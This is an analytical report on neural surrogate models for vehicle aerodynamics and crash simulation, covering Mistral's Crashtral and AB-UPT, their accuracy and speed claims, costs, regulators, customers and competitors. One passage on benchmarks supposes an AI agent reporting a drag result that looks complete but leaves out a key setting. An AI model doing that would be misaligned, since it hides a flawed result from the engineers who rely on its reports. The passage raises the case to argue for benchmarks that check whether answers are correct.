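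*Faster by Design* (2026), an IBM Research paper on race cars, points out that aerodynamics experts often haven't validated public simulations. These simulations can also contradict one another. DrivAerML and DrivAerNet++ both contain saloon versions of the same basic car, but the wheels turn only in DrivAerNet++, and the two treat turbulence differently. Ashton and colleagues found that the drag coefficients in the two collections overlap only partly.

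A company's archive may have the same problem if its engineers changed solvers, meshes or turbulence models over the years. The network can't infer these settings from the shape of a car, so someone has to record them and supply them as inputs.

### Designs unlike the training data

A solver applies the same equations to every shape, and when something goes wrong, the imbalance of mass and momentum often stays large, which warns the user. A surrogate returns a smooth, plausible field for any input. Researchers found Crashtral's 10 cm error on an unfamiliar pickup and AB-UPT's poor lift predictions for unusual estate cars only because they had the solver's results for comparison.

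Searching for better designs makes such failures more likely. The search tends to move towards the edge of the training range, where there are few examples. It also favours designs whose drag the model underestimates. Suppose 1,000 designs all have the same true drag, and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 drag counts. On average, the design with the lowest predicted drag will look about 6.5 counts better than it is.

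An error bar on each prediction would help, but most aerodynamic surrogates don't provide one, according to *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026). The paper adds error bars to GeoTransolver and Transolver on the DrivAerML cars with a method called conformal prediction. For a single quantity such as drag, the method works like this:

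1. The researchers set aside n cars that the network has not trained on. For each, they calculate the score s = |y − ŷ|/σ, where y is the solver's value, ŷ is the prediction and σ is an estimate of how large the error is likely to be.
2. They sort the scores and, for 90% confidence, pick the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 cars, that is the 90th smallest. They call it q.
3. For a new car, they report the range ŷ ± qσ.

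On average, at least 90% of new cars will fall within their ranges, even if the network is poor, because a poor network gets wide ranges. But this guarantee requires the new cars to come from the same population as the 99, and a design search violates that condition. For pressure fields, ranges that cover 90% of all surface points may also cover nearly every point on most cars and only half the points on a few. The researchers compared several versions of the method and found trade-offs between keeping the ranges narrow and making them reliable for each vehicle.

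*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) tests a surrogate on unfamiliar car shapes. The researchers trained it on fastbacks and applied it to notchbacks and estates. It used a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty typically grows further from its training examples. The uncertainty was concentrated around the rear of the car, where the shapes differ, and was highest for estates. An engineer could use a map of this uncertainty to decide which designs to send to the solver.

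The same paper warns that an uncertainty estimate can be the right size on average and still fail to identify the designs with the largest errors. It can also track local errors well without increasing for an unfamiliar shape. Uncertainty at each point isn't enough to calculate the uncertainty in drag, which also depends on how the errors are related. If the force on each of 9 million surface patches is uncertain by δ, the total is uncertain by 3,000δ when the errors are independent, but by 9 million δ when they all go in the same direction.

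A safer option is to use the surrogate's prediction as a solver's starting guess, as in *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries* (2026). Producing the prediction and passing it to the solver takes about a tenth of a second, and the solver then corrects it until the equations balance. A bad prediction usually slows the solver without making the answer less accurate. It can still affect the answer in flows with more than one stable state, because the starting guess can determine which state the solver finds. This approach also needs a mesh and a solver run for every design, so it loses much of the speed that makes surrogates attractive.

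### Faster than which solver?

Claims about speed depend on the choice of opponent. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed articles that use machine learning to solve equations from fluid mechanics and compare its speed with a standard numerical method. They found 82, of which 76 claimed that machine learning won. In 60 of these 76, or 79%, the comparison was unfair because it broke at least one of two rules:

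- The two methods must be equally accurate or take equally long. A solver also gets faster when its user accepts a larger error, for instance by choosing a coarser mesh.
- The standard method must be an efficient one for the problem.

McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons using stronger standard methods. In seven cases, the standard method beat the neural network. One network that had been 1,000 times faster than the original standard method was only seven times faster than the stronger one. Another had supposedly been 80 times faster but was slightly slower than the stronger method.

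The ten also include an article by Brandstetter, almost certainly the later co-founder of Emmi, and colleagues. It had reported that its network was much faster than standard methods, but McGreivy and Hakim found a standard method 1,000 times faster than the network. Brandstetter largely accepted the criticism in a 2024 article. *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers* still calls the approach promising, but acknowledges that fair comparisons are difficult and asks for stronger benchmark problems.

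The review doesn't directly apply to AB-UPT or Crashtral, because it left out RANS, LES and solid mechanics and covers articles only up to April 2023. The repeated comparisons were mostly on one- and two-dimensional problems, which already have extremely efficient methods. A car simulation with 100 million cells leaves a surrogate much more room for improvement, but the two rules are just as sensible there.

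AB-UPT would probably keep its advantage over a solver run at the same accuracy. In the wheel-rim simulations by Xia and colleagues, going from 98 million cells to 45 million changed the drag coefficient by 4.6 counts. AB-UPT's average drag error on the SUVs was below about 2.5 counts. A coarser mesh would save roughly half the computation but introduce a larger error than AB-UPT does. The comparison is rough because the cars and solvers differ, and the mesh error may be similar for every design.

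The choice of hardware matters more. Many published speed-ups compare a surrogate on a GPU with a solver on ordinary processors, although solvers can run on GPUs too. Ashton and colleagues write that this typically makes them about ten times faster. From the number of operations, they estimate what a simulation would need on one Nvidia GB200, a recent data-centre GPU, at 8 dollars an hour:

| Simulation | Cells | Time on one GPU | Cost |
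|---|---|---|---|
| LES | 500 million | 6.5 hours | $52 |
| RANS | 100 million | 33 minutes | $4.40 |

At the speeds given earlier, AB-UPT would take between half a minute and six minutes to predict 500 million cells, about 70 to 700 times faster than the LES run. It was 1,400 to 14,000 times faster in the earlier comparison with a solver on 1,536 processor cores. For drag alone, AB-UPT would need to predict only the surface cells. This would take about six seconds, which is roughly 3,700 times faster than LES and 300 times faster than RANS. Emmi's researchers timed AB-UPT on an older GPU, so its speed advantage would be larger on identical hardware.

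So the surrogate is still much faster, but the solver is no longer impractically slow. If the estimates are right, a server with eight of these GPUs could simulate about 170 cars with RANS in 12 hours, without any training data. Surrogates may also make solvers even faster. NVIDIA, which sells the GPUs, reports a best-case speed-up of 500 times for the simulation company Ansys from combining GPUs with starting guesses from an AI model.

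Preparing the input takes time as well. *Benchmarking Convolutional Neural Network and Graph Neural Network based Surrogate Models* (2025) tested two surrogates on simulations of a real car, each of which took about 20 hours on 960 cores. Both surrogates predicted the result in under a second, which suggests a speed-up of more than 72,000 times for the prediction alone. Preparing a new shape took about another minute, and loading a large mesh took 40 seconds more. For the whole process on an ordinary processor, the paper claims a speed-up of at least 600 times.

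*Towards scalable surrogate models based on Neural Fields* (2025) presents a model that predicts the flow over an aircraft in under a tenth of a second, while the solver needed 19 hours on 64 processors. The researchers put the speed-up at six orders of magnitude, but add that this ignores training time and that the surrogate is less accurate. The model placed the shock wave too far forward near the root of the wing and too far back near the tip.

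### How many designs pay for a model?

In *CarBench*, Elrefaie and colleagues put the simulations behind their benchmark at more than three million processor hours, while training each type of network took at most a few hundred GPU hours. A surrogate saves money only once its users have evaluated enough designs to recover both costs:

n = (data cost + training cost) / (solver cost per run − inference cost per run)

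The SUV tests in *AB-UPT for Automotive and Aerospace Applications* give realistic inputs: about 1,600 training simulations, 13.5 hours of training and 34 seconds for a full prediction. At 8 dollars an hour, training costs 108 dollars and a prediction 8 cents. With LES runs at 52 dollars each,

n = (1,600 × 52 + 108) / (52 − 0.08) ≈ 1,605

The model therefore saves nothing until engineers have evaluated about 1,600 further designs. Changing the price of a simulation hardly affects this number, because it raises the cost of the training data and the saving per design together. The number of new simulations matters much more:

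| Source of training data | New simulations | Break-even with LES | Break-even with RANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new | 1,600 | 1,605 designs | 1,655 designs |
| Pre-trained model, adapted | 100 | 103 designs | 127 designs |
| Company archive | 0 | 3 designs | 25 designs |

Including the 400 or so simulations the researchers kept for checking and testing the model would raise the first figure to about 2,000. But 56 simulations were enough to predict the airliner's lift well.

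BMW runs thousands of crash simulations a week, according to DRIVEN Car Guide's *BMW and Mistral AI team up to make crash testing smarter*, so it is close to the case of a company that already has an archive of simulations. New simulations can be almost as good as an archive if engineers would have run them anyway to assess designs, because training the model is then the only extra step.

The pre-trained case looks better than it is because it leaves out the supplier's price. A hypothetical licence fee of 100,000 dollars would add more than 1,900 designs to the break-even point with LES runs at 52 dollars each, but only about 133 with runs at 750 dollars each, which the most detailed crash simulations might cost. Pre-trained models therefore make most economic sense where each simulation is expensive. The calculation also assumes that 100 simulations make the model accurate enough. Crashtral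 still had an average error of 17 mm after 100 simulations, which may be too much for some decisions.

Labour can cost as much as computing. At 100 dollars an hour, two weeks of an engineer's time to clean up old simulations costs as much as 154 LES runs. A manufacturer may still want a surrogate that saves no money, because engineers can run the training simulations in advance, over weekends if necessary, and then get answers within seconds when they have to choose a shape.

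### What regulators accept

Simulation already plays a limited role in vehicle approval. In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles. They must take reasonable care and can use simulation as part of their evidence, but the road safety agency NHTSA can buy a car and crash-test it. If the car fails, the maker may have to recall it, even if the simulation predicted it would pass.

In the European Union, an authority approves each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. The rules allow "virtual testing" for certain requirements if the manufacturer first shows that its computer model agrees with physical tests. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings, has also begun to use manufacturers' simulations alongside physical tests for some side impacts. Elrefaie and colleagues likewise remark that crash simulation increasingly supports virtual testing.

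Aviation authorities take a similar view. For large aircraft, US rules accept structural analysis only for kinds of structure where experience has shown the method to be reliable. Otherwise, the manufacturer must run tests. Engineers have decades of such experience with established solvers but very little with neural surrogates.

There is no well-known case of a regulator accepting a surrogate's prediction alone as proof that a car or an aircraft complies, and Mistral doesn't claim one in its launch post. The published tests would be weak evidence for a regulator, because most compare the surrogate with a solver rather than with a physical test. A more basic problem for Crashtral is that it doesn't simulate a dummy, and frontal crash rules limit the forces and movements that a dummy experiences.

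In *Automotive Crash Dynamics Modeling Accelerated with Machine Learning*, engineers at Nvidia and General Motors call finite element analysis the "undisputed gold standard" for virtual validation. They say their own surrogate models don't yet match the solver's accuracy, and recommend using them for early design. Surrogates could still help with approval indirectly, for example by finding the version of a car that is most likely to fail so the manufacturer can test it.

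### From thousands of variants to one prototype

The evidence supports using surrogates to narrow down the designs, solvers to check those that remain, and physical tests to confirm the final ones. Suppose a team wants to compare the drag of 10,000 variants of an SUV. AB-UPT takes 2.1 seconds per variant if it predicts only the surface, so all 10,000 would take about six hours on one GPU and cost less than 50 dollars. Running LES on the best 50 would cost another 2,600 dollars. Running LES on all 10,000 would cost 520,000 dollars and take 65,000 GPU hours.

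The surrogate's error determines how many designs the solver should check. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 2.5 counts, the difference between two errors has a standard deviation of √2 × 2.5 ≈ 3.5 counts. A reasonable rule is to run the solver on every design within two standard deviations, or about 7 counts, of the predicted best. If hundreds of designs fall within that margin, the surrogate isn't accurate enough to choose between them, and the team needs more solver runs or a better model.

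The team should also simulate a few designs that the surrogate rejected. Otherwise, the team would miss any good design whose drag the surrogate overestimated. They can then add all the new simulations to the training set, which gives the surrogate examples from the region being searched. Its predictions there should be more reliable after another round of training and searching.

For crashes, the same process would start with variants of sheet thickness or material in a vehicle the team has already used to fine-tune Crashtral. The solver would then simulate the best ones with dummies, belts and airbags, and in the partial and side impacts that Crashtral can't yet predict. The team would build and physically test prototypes of only a few designs. Those tests remain necessary even when the surrogate's predictions match the solver's perfectly, since both can contain the same error, such as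 an exaggerated peak force.

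## How does Mistral sell physics AI, and who uses it?

Mistral sells physics AI as a project in which its engineers adapt a model to a customer's simulations and install it where the customer wants. Several large manufacturers have announced that they work with Mistral, but none seems to have published measured savings from a surrogate model.

### What a customer buys

Under Mistral's current offer to manufacturers, a project starts with choosing a use case and agreeing on how to measure success. Mistral's experts then turn the customer's engineering standards into tests with pass marks, train or adapt models on the customer's data, and connect them to the software engineers already use. Surrogates can learn from "CFD, flow, and crash-test data". They can run in the customer's own data centre, in a private cloud or at the edge (on a computer close to the machine). Edge computing mostly suits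 digital twins.

Mistral does not publish a price for such a project. Much of it is labour, so the cost probably depends heavily on the state of the customer's archive.

Mistral adapts models with a system called Forge, which it introduced mainly as a way to train language models on a company's documents, code and records. Forge supports pre-training on large amounts of data, further training for particular tasks, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Reinforcement learning has little obvious use in training a surrogate, because the solver supplies the correct answer for every training example. Unlike a language model, a surrogate also needs software that turns finite element files into patches, parts and connectors.

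Mistral plans to offer Crashtral through Forge once it releases the weights. Customers could then fine-tune the model with Mistral's team and keep control of their data. Until then, Crashtral is available only as an early preview.

### One round of a design loop

Mistral wants to combine surrogates with AI agents. In its launch post, Mistral writes that engineers would define what they want and verify the outcome, while "the stack executes in between". For a car's front structure, one round could look like this:

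| Step | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. An engineer sets a goal, such as a lower occupant load without more than 2 kg of extra steel | Ordinary practice |
| 2. An agent proposes a variant, such as a thicker front rail | Promised |
| 3. The agent enters the change in the finite element model | Promised |
| 4. Crashtral predicts the crash | Shown in tests and an online demonstration |
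| 5. The agent compares the result with the goal and tries another variant | Promised |
| 6. A solver simulates the best few variants | Ordinary practice when an engineer starts the runs |
| 7. The engineer checks the results and adds them to the training data | Possible now, but Mistral has published no example |

The online demonstration lets visitors change a vehicle's design and see Crashtral's prediction for the new variant. For some vehicles, they can also compare the predictions with the solver's results. Because visitors make the changes themselves, the demonstration covers step 4 but not the agent's part of the loop.

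The closest published example of steps 2 and 5 is the wing search by Paischer and colleagues, in which search algorithms used AB-UPT to score wing shapes. The search didn't use the kind of engineering software that a car company uses. Mistral announced step 3 in May but didn't give a success rate.

Step 3 may be the hardest to trust. An agent could delete a weld or leave two sheets overlapping by mistake, and Crashtral would still predict a plausible crash. The solver would expose some of these mistakes in the few variants it simulates, but a good design that the agent entered wrongly might never reach the solver.

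The solver runs also limit how much time the loop saves. Suppose an agent tries 200 variants of an existing car on a mesh of 20 million nodes. At four and a half minutes per crash, Crashtral needs 15 hours on one GPU. The team then simulates the best five one after another, each for 24 hours on 1,000 cores, so the whole loop takes 5.6 days. Simulating all 200 variants the same way would take 200 days, so the loop is about 36 times faster, although Crashtral is 320 times faster than the solver.

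If the car is new to Crashtral and the team must first run 100 simulations for fine-tuning, the total rises to almost 106 days. The loop is then less than twice as fast as the solver alone. More cores would shorten both times, but the ratio would stay similar. So the time saved, like the money saved, depends on having a large archive of suitable simulations.

### BMW's petabyte of crashes

BMW has such an archive. It announced its partnership with Mistral on 28 May, according to MarkLines' *BMW partners with Mistral AI, France to transform crash simulation with AI*. Mistral held its conference in Paris the same day. According to the press release, Fischer's *BMW Group and Mistral AI advance AI in crash simulation*, the archive holds more than one petabyte (a million gigabytes), and BMW runs thousands of new virtual crashes a week.

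By a rough calculation, the archive probably does not hold full results for all of BMW's past simulations. On a mesh of 20 million nodes, storing three displacements per node and two values per element at four bytes each takes about 400 megabytes for one moment, or 12 gigabytes for 30 moments. A petabyte would hold about 83,000 such crashes. At 2,000 a week, BMW would fill it in less than ten months, but it says the archive took many years to build. BMW has probably deleted many of the full results and kept summaries, or used much smaller meshes in the past. Training a surrogate like Crashtral requires the full results. Even a third of 83,000 would be a very large training set, since Crashtral was trained on 40,000 coarser simulations.

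BMW wants to use the data for what it calls Large Industry Models, AI systems trained on engineering and simulation data from its own industry. It is unclear whether these will be surrogates. In July, BMW Group (2026) said the aim was to analyse virtual crash tests faster. Its examples are finding where a structure absorbs energy, how materials behave under stress, and which anomalies deserve a closer look. It describes the AI as a copilot for engineers, not a replacement.

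BMW has also demonstrated an assistant called Crash Intelligence, according to Tarmac Life's *BMW is teaching AI how cars crash*. Engineers ask it questions in ordinary language, and it finds the relevant simulations, summarises them and adds context from earlier tests. Such a tool reduces the time engineers spend reading results but doesn't make the solver produce them any faster.

Auffray's *Sur l’IA industrielle, BMW repense l’analyse des crash tests* likewise describes a foundation model that specialises in analysing crash tests. BMW is developing the model and integrating it into its work, and aims to use it later in aerodynamics, robotics and production. Mistral's broader description, "industry-specific AI models for crash simulation", could include a surrogate. The two companies may well be building one, but BMW's public examples are about analysis, and Faisal does not list BMW among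 the companies testing or considering Crashtral. BMW has not said how much time the project has saved.

### Stellantis and the other carmakers

Stellantis, which owns Jeep, Peugeot and Fiat, is the only carmaker reported to be testing Crashtral. Faisal writes that Stellantis is comparing the model with its own crash data. BFM Bourse's *Stellantis : Mistral AI s'attaque à la simulation de crash automobile* also links Stellantis to the model. Mistral says that customers and partners "are starting to evaluate" Crashtral on their data, so results are unlikely this early.

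Stellantis could easily set up a useful test of Crashtral, fine-tuning it on the older half of an existing car's simulations and checking whether it ranks the newer half correctly. This would be closer to real use than splitting the simulations at random, because engineers always predict designs that come after the ones in their archive. If Stellantis published the results, they would be the first evidence from a carmaker's own vehicles.

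Mistral's older relationship with Stellantis concerns language models. Mistral's *Building a more intelligent car* (2026), a case study from April, covers data analysis, product development and an assistant for drivers. Reuters' *Stellantis and Mistral AI expand their AI strategic partnership* (2025) quotes Ned Curic, then Stellantis's head of engineering and technology, as saying that analyses that used to take weeks now took minutes. Curic was talking about the analysis of company data, not about surrogates, and he said this 15 months before Mistral bought Emmi.

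Faisal also reports that Tata Motors is exploring a collaboration on Crashtral and that Tata Consultancy Services, an IT services company in the same group, is evaluating the model for industrial use.

### ASML, Airbus, Safran and Siemens Energy

Mistral gives only one figure for any of these customers, saying that ASML "is identifying sub-system errors 70% faster". It doesn't explain how ASML measured this. A search that used to take ten hours would now take three if "70% faster" means 70% less time, or almost six if it means 1.7 times the speed.

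The figure probably has little to do with physics AI, because finding a fault in a machine is different from predicting a physical field. Language models could find faults by reading error logs and maintenance records, and ASML was already one of the first companies to train models through Forge. In May, Mistral described its work with ASML on surrogates and control loops, but that work has no published results.

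Airbus is a launch customer for the simulation part of Mistral's industrial package, according to The Next Web's *Mistral launches Industrial Engineering AI with Airbus, BMW and EDF*. In the statement Mistral uses to advertise its offer, Airbus's head of digital technology speaks only of the future, saying that the partnership "paves the way" for valuable applications and that the company is "building the foundations" for them. The statement does not mention aerodynamics or any other kind of simulation.

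Even less is known about Safran and Siemens Energy. Mistral named both as partners in the launch post and displays Siemens Energy's logo in its offer to manufacturers, but it has described no physics AI project with either. Both companies make turbines, so surrogates could plausibly help them, but there is no evidence here that either company uses one.

The Next Web also lists the French electricity company EDF and the shipping group CMA CGM as launch customers. It says Mistral has not disclosed contract values, revenue targets or how widely the customers use the product. It also says Airbus, BMW and EDF have large AI programmes of their own. Mistral could end up running a few pilot projects alongside those programmes.

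In the Crashtral post, Mistral says that ten leading companies, including five of Europe's ten largest industrial companies, chose it in 2026 as their partner for AI in engineering. This is good evidence that manufacturers want to work with Mistral, but weak evidence of demand for surrogates, because these customers may be buying coding assistants, document search or computing capacity.

### The Nvidia partnership and the missing benchmarks

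Buyers could judge the models more easily if there were independent tests. On 21 October, Mistral announced that it would develop public benchmarks and open datasets with Nvidia. Some of the benchmarks will let engineers compare the accuracy and speed of physics models. Others will test agents on computer-aided engineering and chip-design software. The companies want to measure whether an agent can operate the tools, finish a multi-step task and get a technically correct result, and how much time and computing it needs.

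The most important requirement is that the result be correct. An agent can repair a car's geometry, make a mesh, run the solver and report a drag coefficient without an error, even if it did not set the wheels to rotate. A benchmark that only checks whether the agent finished would pass this run. The benchmark's designers therefore need reference answers from experts. They also have to decide how far an agent's answer may differ from those references when the experts' own meshes and turbulence models give different values.

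The rest of the partnership is about building such workflows. Mistral plans to combine Mistral Large 4, its largest language model, with its software for generating simulation data and training surrogates, and speed these up with Nvidia's programming libraries. It also wants to connect its models to Omniverse, Nvidia's software for 3D scenes, to create virtual objects ready for simulation.

The October announcement contains no release dates, and no benchmark or dataset from the partnership seems to have appeared by early December. The simulations that Mistral's researchers collected for Crashtral would be an obvious candidate for release, because they use public vehicle models and an open-source solver and would expose no customer's secrets. Researchers can already use public datasets of car aerodynamics and CarCrashNet, which Elrefaie and colleagues released five months before the partnership.

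Neil Ashton, Mistral's vice president of computational engineering, is well placed to lead this work. He was first author of both DrivAerML and *Fluid Intelligence*, and he has worked at Nvidia, Mistral's partner. DAC's speaker profile, *Neil Ashton*, describes him as a distinguished engineer at Nvidia, where he was product architect for computer-aided engineering. Before that, he led the technical side of computer-aided engineering at Amazon's cloud business, did research at Oxford and worked on Formula 1 cars.

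Ashton said in October that the benchmarks should be "rigorous enough to validate agents" on real engineering work. But Mistral and Nvidia both sell products that would appear in the rankings, and they would know the test cases better than anyone else. The benchmarks would be more credible if an outside group kept part of the test data secret and ran every model itself.

### What a carmaker could do with the weights

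Mistral plans to publish Crashtral's weights in January 2027 on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. It argues that this helps carmakers keep their designs secret, because a carmaker that has the weights can run the model without sending an unreleased design to anyone. Ashton told Dotson that the engineering sector is "deeply sensitive about its IP and its data".

The carmaker could also fine-tune the model without Mistral by converting its finite element models into Crashtral's input format, training on part of its archive and testing on the rest. By Razzaq's figures, a single GPU server is enough for the medium-sized model. If the archive had no suitable simulations, running 100 new ones at 7,000 core-hours each would cost about $22,000 in total at the cloud price used earlier. That is less than Toyota's 2010 estimate for one physical crash test.

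Skilled people would be harder to find. They would have to write or adapt the conversion and training software, unless Mistral publishes its own, and then find out which designs the model fails on. The fine-tuned weights would also be sensitive, because they contain information about the vehicles in the training data. But the carmaker could keep using its version if Mistral raised its prices or dropped the product. It could also hire another company to do the work, and Tata Consultancy Services might be interested.

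All of this depends on the licence, which does not seem to be public yet. "Open weights" only means that others can download the parameters, and Mistral's terms for using them have varied. In December 2025, it released Mistral Large 3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify the model commercially. That month it also released Devstral 2, a coding model, under a licence that excludes companies with more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue. Every large carmaker is far above that limit. If Crashtral had similar terms, universities and small engineering firms could use the weights freely, but BMW and Stellantis would still need a contract with Mistral.

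## Who else sells such models, and how do they differ?

Startups, simulation companies and Nvidia already offered surrogates for cars and aircraft when Mistral bought Emmi. Some have larger engineering teams, or own solvers that manufacturers have used for decades. Mistral differs mainly in developing its own large language models. It also seems to be the only one that has promised open weights for a crash model trained on several vehicles.

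### PhysicsX and Neural Concept

PhysicsX, a London company, is probably the closest competitor. According to The Next Web, two former Formula 1 engineers, Jacomo Corbo and Robin Tuluie, founded it in 2019, and its platform combines AI predictions with numerical simulation. PhysicsX (2026) announced in June that it had raised $300 million at a valuation of about $2.4 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Backs $2.4 Billion Startup Building AI for Manufacturing* (2026) puts the company's valuation in the previous round at almost $1 billion.

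PhysicsX has more than 300 employees, so investors valued it at up to $8 million per employee. At the rumoured price, Mistral paid about $11 million for each of Emmi's researchers and engineers, which is high but not far above the market.

PhysicsX has also published one of the most useful tests of how surrogates cope with unfamiliar cars. For PhysicsX's *Scaling Physics AI for Automotive Aerodynamics* (2026), its engineers collected 260 car designs from public 3D libraries, made about 100 variants of each and simulated the airflow around them. The resulting dataset, PXNetCar, is private and contained 20,486 RANS simulations in March. They trained a version of Transolver on most of it and tested the network on new variants of the training cars and on 12 designs that they had left out entirely. They did similar tests with two public collections:

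| Training data | Pressure error, familiar cars | Pressure error, unfamiliar cars | Drag ranking, familiar cars | Drag ranking, unfamiliar cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT-SUV | 5.2% | 9.6% | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| DrivAerNet++ | 13.5% | 19.9% | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| PXNetCar | 15.1% | 39.1% | 0.81 | 0.77 |

Drag ranking is the rank correlation between predicted and simulated drag, and engineers typically want it above 0.9. No model reached that on unfamiliar cars. The pressure error rose most on PXNetCar, where the unfamiliar cars differ most from the training data.

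On familiar cars from the two public collections, PhysicsX reports the lowest surface pressure errors so far, ahead of AB-UPT. It took the AB-UPT figures from earlier papers and converted the units rather than running the model. PhysicsX's network also predicts the drag coefficient as a separate output, which was more accurate than adding up the predicted surface forces.

Changing the solver worsened predictions even more than changing the car. The model trained on SHIFT-SUV estates had a rank correlation of only 0.08 on estates from DrivAerNet++, which is little better than guessing. PhysicsX can't fully separate the two effects, because the collections differ in both cars and solvers. But when it trained one model on all three collections, with the source of each simulation as an extra input, the correlation on the same DrivAerNet++ estates rose to 0.74. PhysicsX has not yet tested a solver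 that is missing from the training data, though many new customers would use one.

PhysicsX hopes to get the average drag error on unfamiliar cars down to about five counts with around 100,000 designs. That looks optimistic. With 18,804 training simulations, the error on the 12 unfamiliar designs was 32 counts. In a separate experiment, the drag error shrank in proportion to N^(−0.183), where N is the number of training simulations. At that rate, 100,000 simulations would give

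32 × (18,804/100,000)^0.183 ≈ 24 counts

The company says it wants to improve the exponent, but from this starting point it would need about 1.1, six times the measured value. For now, a carmaker will probably have to supply simulations of its own cars whichever company it chooses.

Neural Concept, a spin-off from the Swiss university EPFL, emphasises the software around the model. Its product works directly with CAD shapes, so designers can use it in their normal work. Goldman Sachs' *Neural Concept Closes $100M Funding Round* (2025) lists General Motors, Renault and Safran among more than 50 customers. It also claims that the product saves customers $50 million a year, but doesn't explain the calculation. If that is the total for all customers, it comes to about $1 million each. Safran is also one of Mistral's named partners, so manufacturers evidently don't always commit to a single supplier.

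### Luminary Cloud and SHIFT-Crash

Luminary Cloud sells both a flow solver and surrogate models. Its *SHIFT* describes a process in which a customer generates simulations of its own designs on Luminary's platform, fine-tunes a pre-trained model on them and gets the predictions in a design program. Luminary promises that this takes "hours rather than months". It generated the simulations for its SUV model with its own solver, but the model uses Nvidia's DoMINO network.

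In April 2026 Luminary launched SHIFT-Crash, eight months before Mistral introduced Crashtral. Owning a flow solver was no help here, because crashes need a different kind of solver. Luminary used OpenRadioss, the same free program as Mistral, and the dataset page, Luminary Cloud's *SHIFT-Crash* (2026), gives enough detail to compare the two:

| | SHIFT-Crash | Crashtral |
|---|---|---|
| Training simulations | About 5,000 | About 40,000 |
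| Vehicles | One (2010 Toyota Yaris) | Eight |
| Nodes per mesh | 0.39 million | 0.7 to 2.7 million |
| Impact | Rigid wall at 56 km/h | Rigid wall at 56 km/h |
| Time between states | 10 milliseconds | 5 milliseconds |
| Public release | Training data, for non-commercial use | Weights, planned for January 2027 |

Luminary varied four dimensions of the Yaris, such as its width and the length of its front rails, along with the thickness and strength of the rails' steel. The steel is 1.2 to 2.5 mm thick. A flat plate's buckling stress grows with the square of its thickness, so the thickest rails withstand about four times as much stress before buckling as the thinnest. The training data therefore include examples of the front of one car collapsing in very different ways.

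Like CarCrashNet, the data mark the elements that the solver removed because they were too distorted, so a network could learn where metal tears.

DEVELOP3D reports Luminary's claim that the error is below 3%, without saying what it is a percentage of. Luminary also claims that what the model learns from one vehicle carries over to others, even in different classes. The training data contain only one car, so they can't show this. Mistral, by contrast, tested Crashtral on an unfamiliar pickup and reported that it did poorly before fine-tuning.

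The comparison of "seconds" with 10 to 12 hours for a conventional simulation also needs some caution. Luminary's mesh has about 378,000 elements, so the solver should need far less time for it than for an industrial model. Ansys says full-vehicle models with 40 to 50 million elements, more than 100 times as many, are not uncommon. Such a simulation takes 25 to 30 hours on 700 to 1,000 processors.

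### Nvidia's free toolkit

PhysicsNeMo is Nvidia's collection of software for building and training surrogates. Nvidia releases it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, and offers pre-trained models that developers can download and adapt. It can afford to give the software away because companies that train surrogates need GPUs, which Nvidia sells. Nvidia therefore has reason to help nearly everyone in this market. It owns shares in PhysicsX, Luminary uses its network, and Neural Concept and Mistral work with it.

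A carmaker with the right specialists can build a crash surrogate without Mistral or any other seller of models, as the work by Curtosi and colleagues on side impacts shows. They developed part of the work with the PhysicsNeMo toolkit, and SEAT provided the vehicle model and the computers. The simulations stayed confidential, and the project had no outside grant. But this was a research project on variants of one vehicle, and a company would still have to maintain the surrogate and connect it to its engineers' software.

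Nvidia and General Motors presented Nvidia's own crash networks in *Automotive Crash Dynamics Modeling Accelerated with Machine Learning*. These networks are still less accurate than a solver, so they aren't a finished alternative either.

### The owners of the established solvers

The largest simulation vendors have been merging. Synopsys, which makes software for designing chips, bought Ansys in July 2025 for about $35 billion. Ansys owns the crash solver LS-DYNA and sells a surrogate tool called SimAI. Customers train SimAI on their own simulations and can add new ones later. It first succeeded with airflow, and Ansys says it also works for crashes.

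Siemens (2025) completed its purchase of Altair in March 2025, for about $10 billion. The crash solver Radioss had been a commercial product for more than 30 years when Altair (2022) released it as open source under the name OpenRadioss. Siemens therefore now owns the company behind the free solver that Mistral and Luminary both used. It also makes Simcenter STAR-CCM+, with which PhysicsX generated its car data, and it is an investor in PhysicsX. (Siemens Energy, Mistral's partner, has been a separate company since 2020.)

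Dassault Systèmes owns the Abaqus structural solver and CATIA, a CAD program common among car and aircraft makers. It could connect surrogates to both, but it doesn't seem to have published a test that would allow a comparison with AB-UPT or Crashtral.

| Company | Training data | Own solver | Open code, data or weights | Public tests | Route to the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Customers' archives, own crash simulations | No | AB-UPT code; Crashtral weights planned | Cars, wings, crashes | Custom projects; agents promised |
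| PhysicsX | Private car data, customers' data | No | Car data are private | Car aerodynamics | Own platform |
| Neural Concept | Mostly customers' data | No | None announced | No figures in its funding announcement | Works on CAD shapes |
| Luminary Cloud | Own simulations | For airflow | Some data, non-commercial | SUVs | Own cloud platform, design programs |
| Nvidia | Mostly users' data | No industrial solver | Code and some models | Cars, crashes | Toolkit for developers |
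| Synopsys, Siemens, Dassault Systèmes | Mostly customers' data | Yes | OpenRadioss (Siemens) | Few comparable ones | Existing CAD and simulation software |

### What a solver owner can do more easily

A company with its own solver can produce training data without buying licences. Crashtral's training data would have cost Mistral much more with a commercial solver licensed by the core. PhysicsX depends on Siemens for its data, although Siemens sells competing software.

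The PhysicsX results also suggest a technical advantage for a vendor that pre-trains its model with the solver and settings its customers already use. If a surrogate trained on one solver's output fails on another's, those customers should need fewer simulations of their own to adapt the model.

Engineers have also spent years comparing these solvers with physical tests. A surrogate inside the same program could send a doubtful design to the solver with the mesh, materials and boundary conditions already in place. The manufacturer already has a contract and trained staff, so it may prefer to add a feature to its licence rather than run a separate project with Mistral's engineers.

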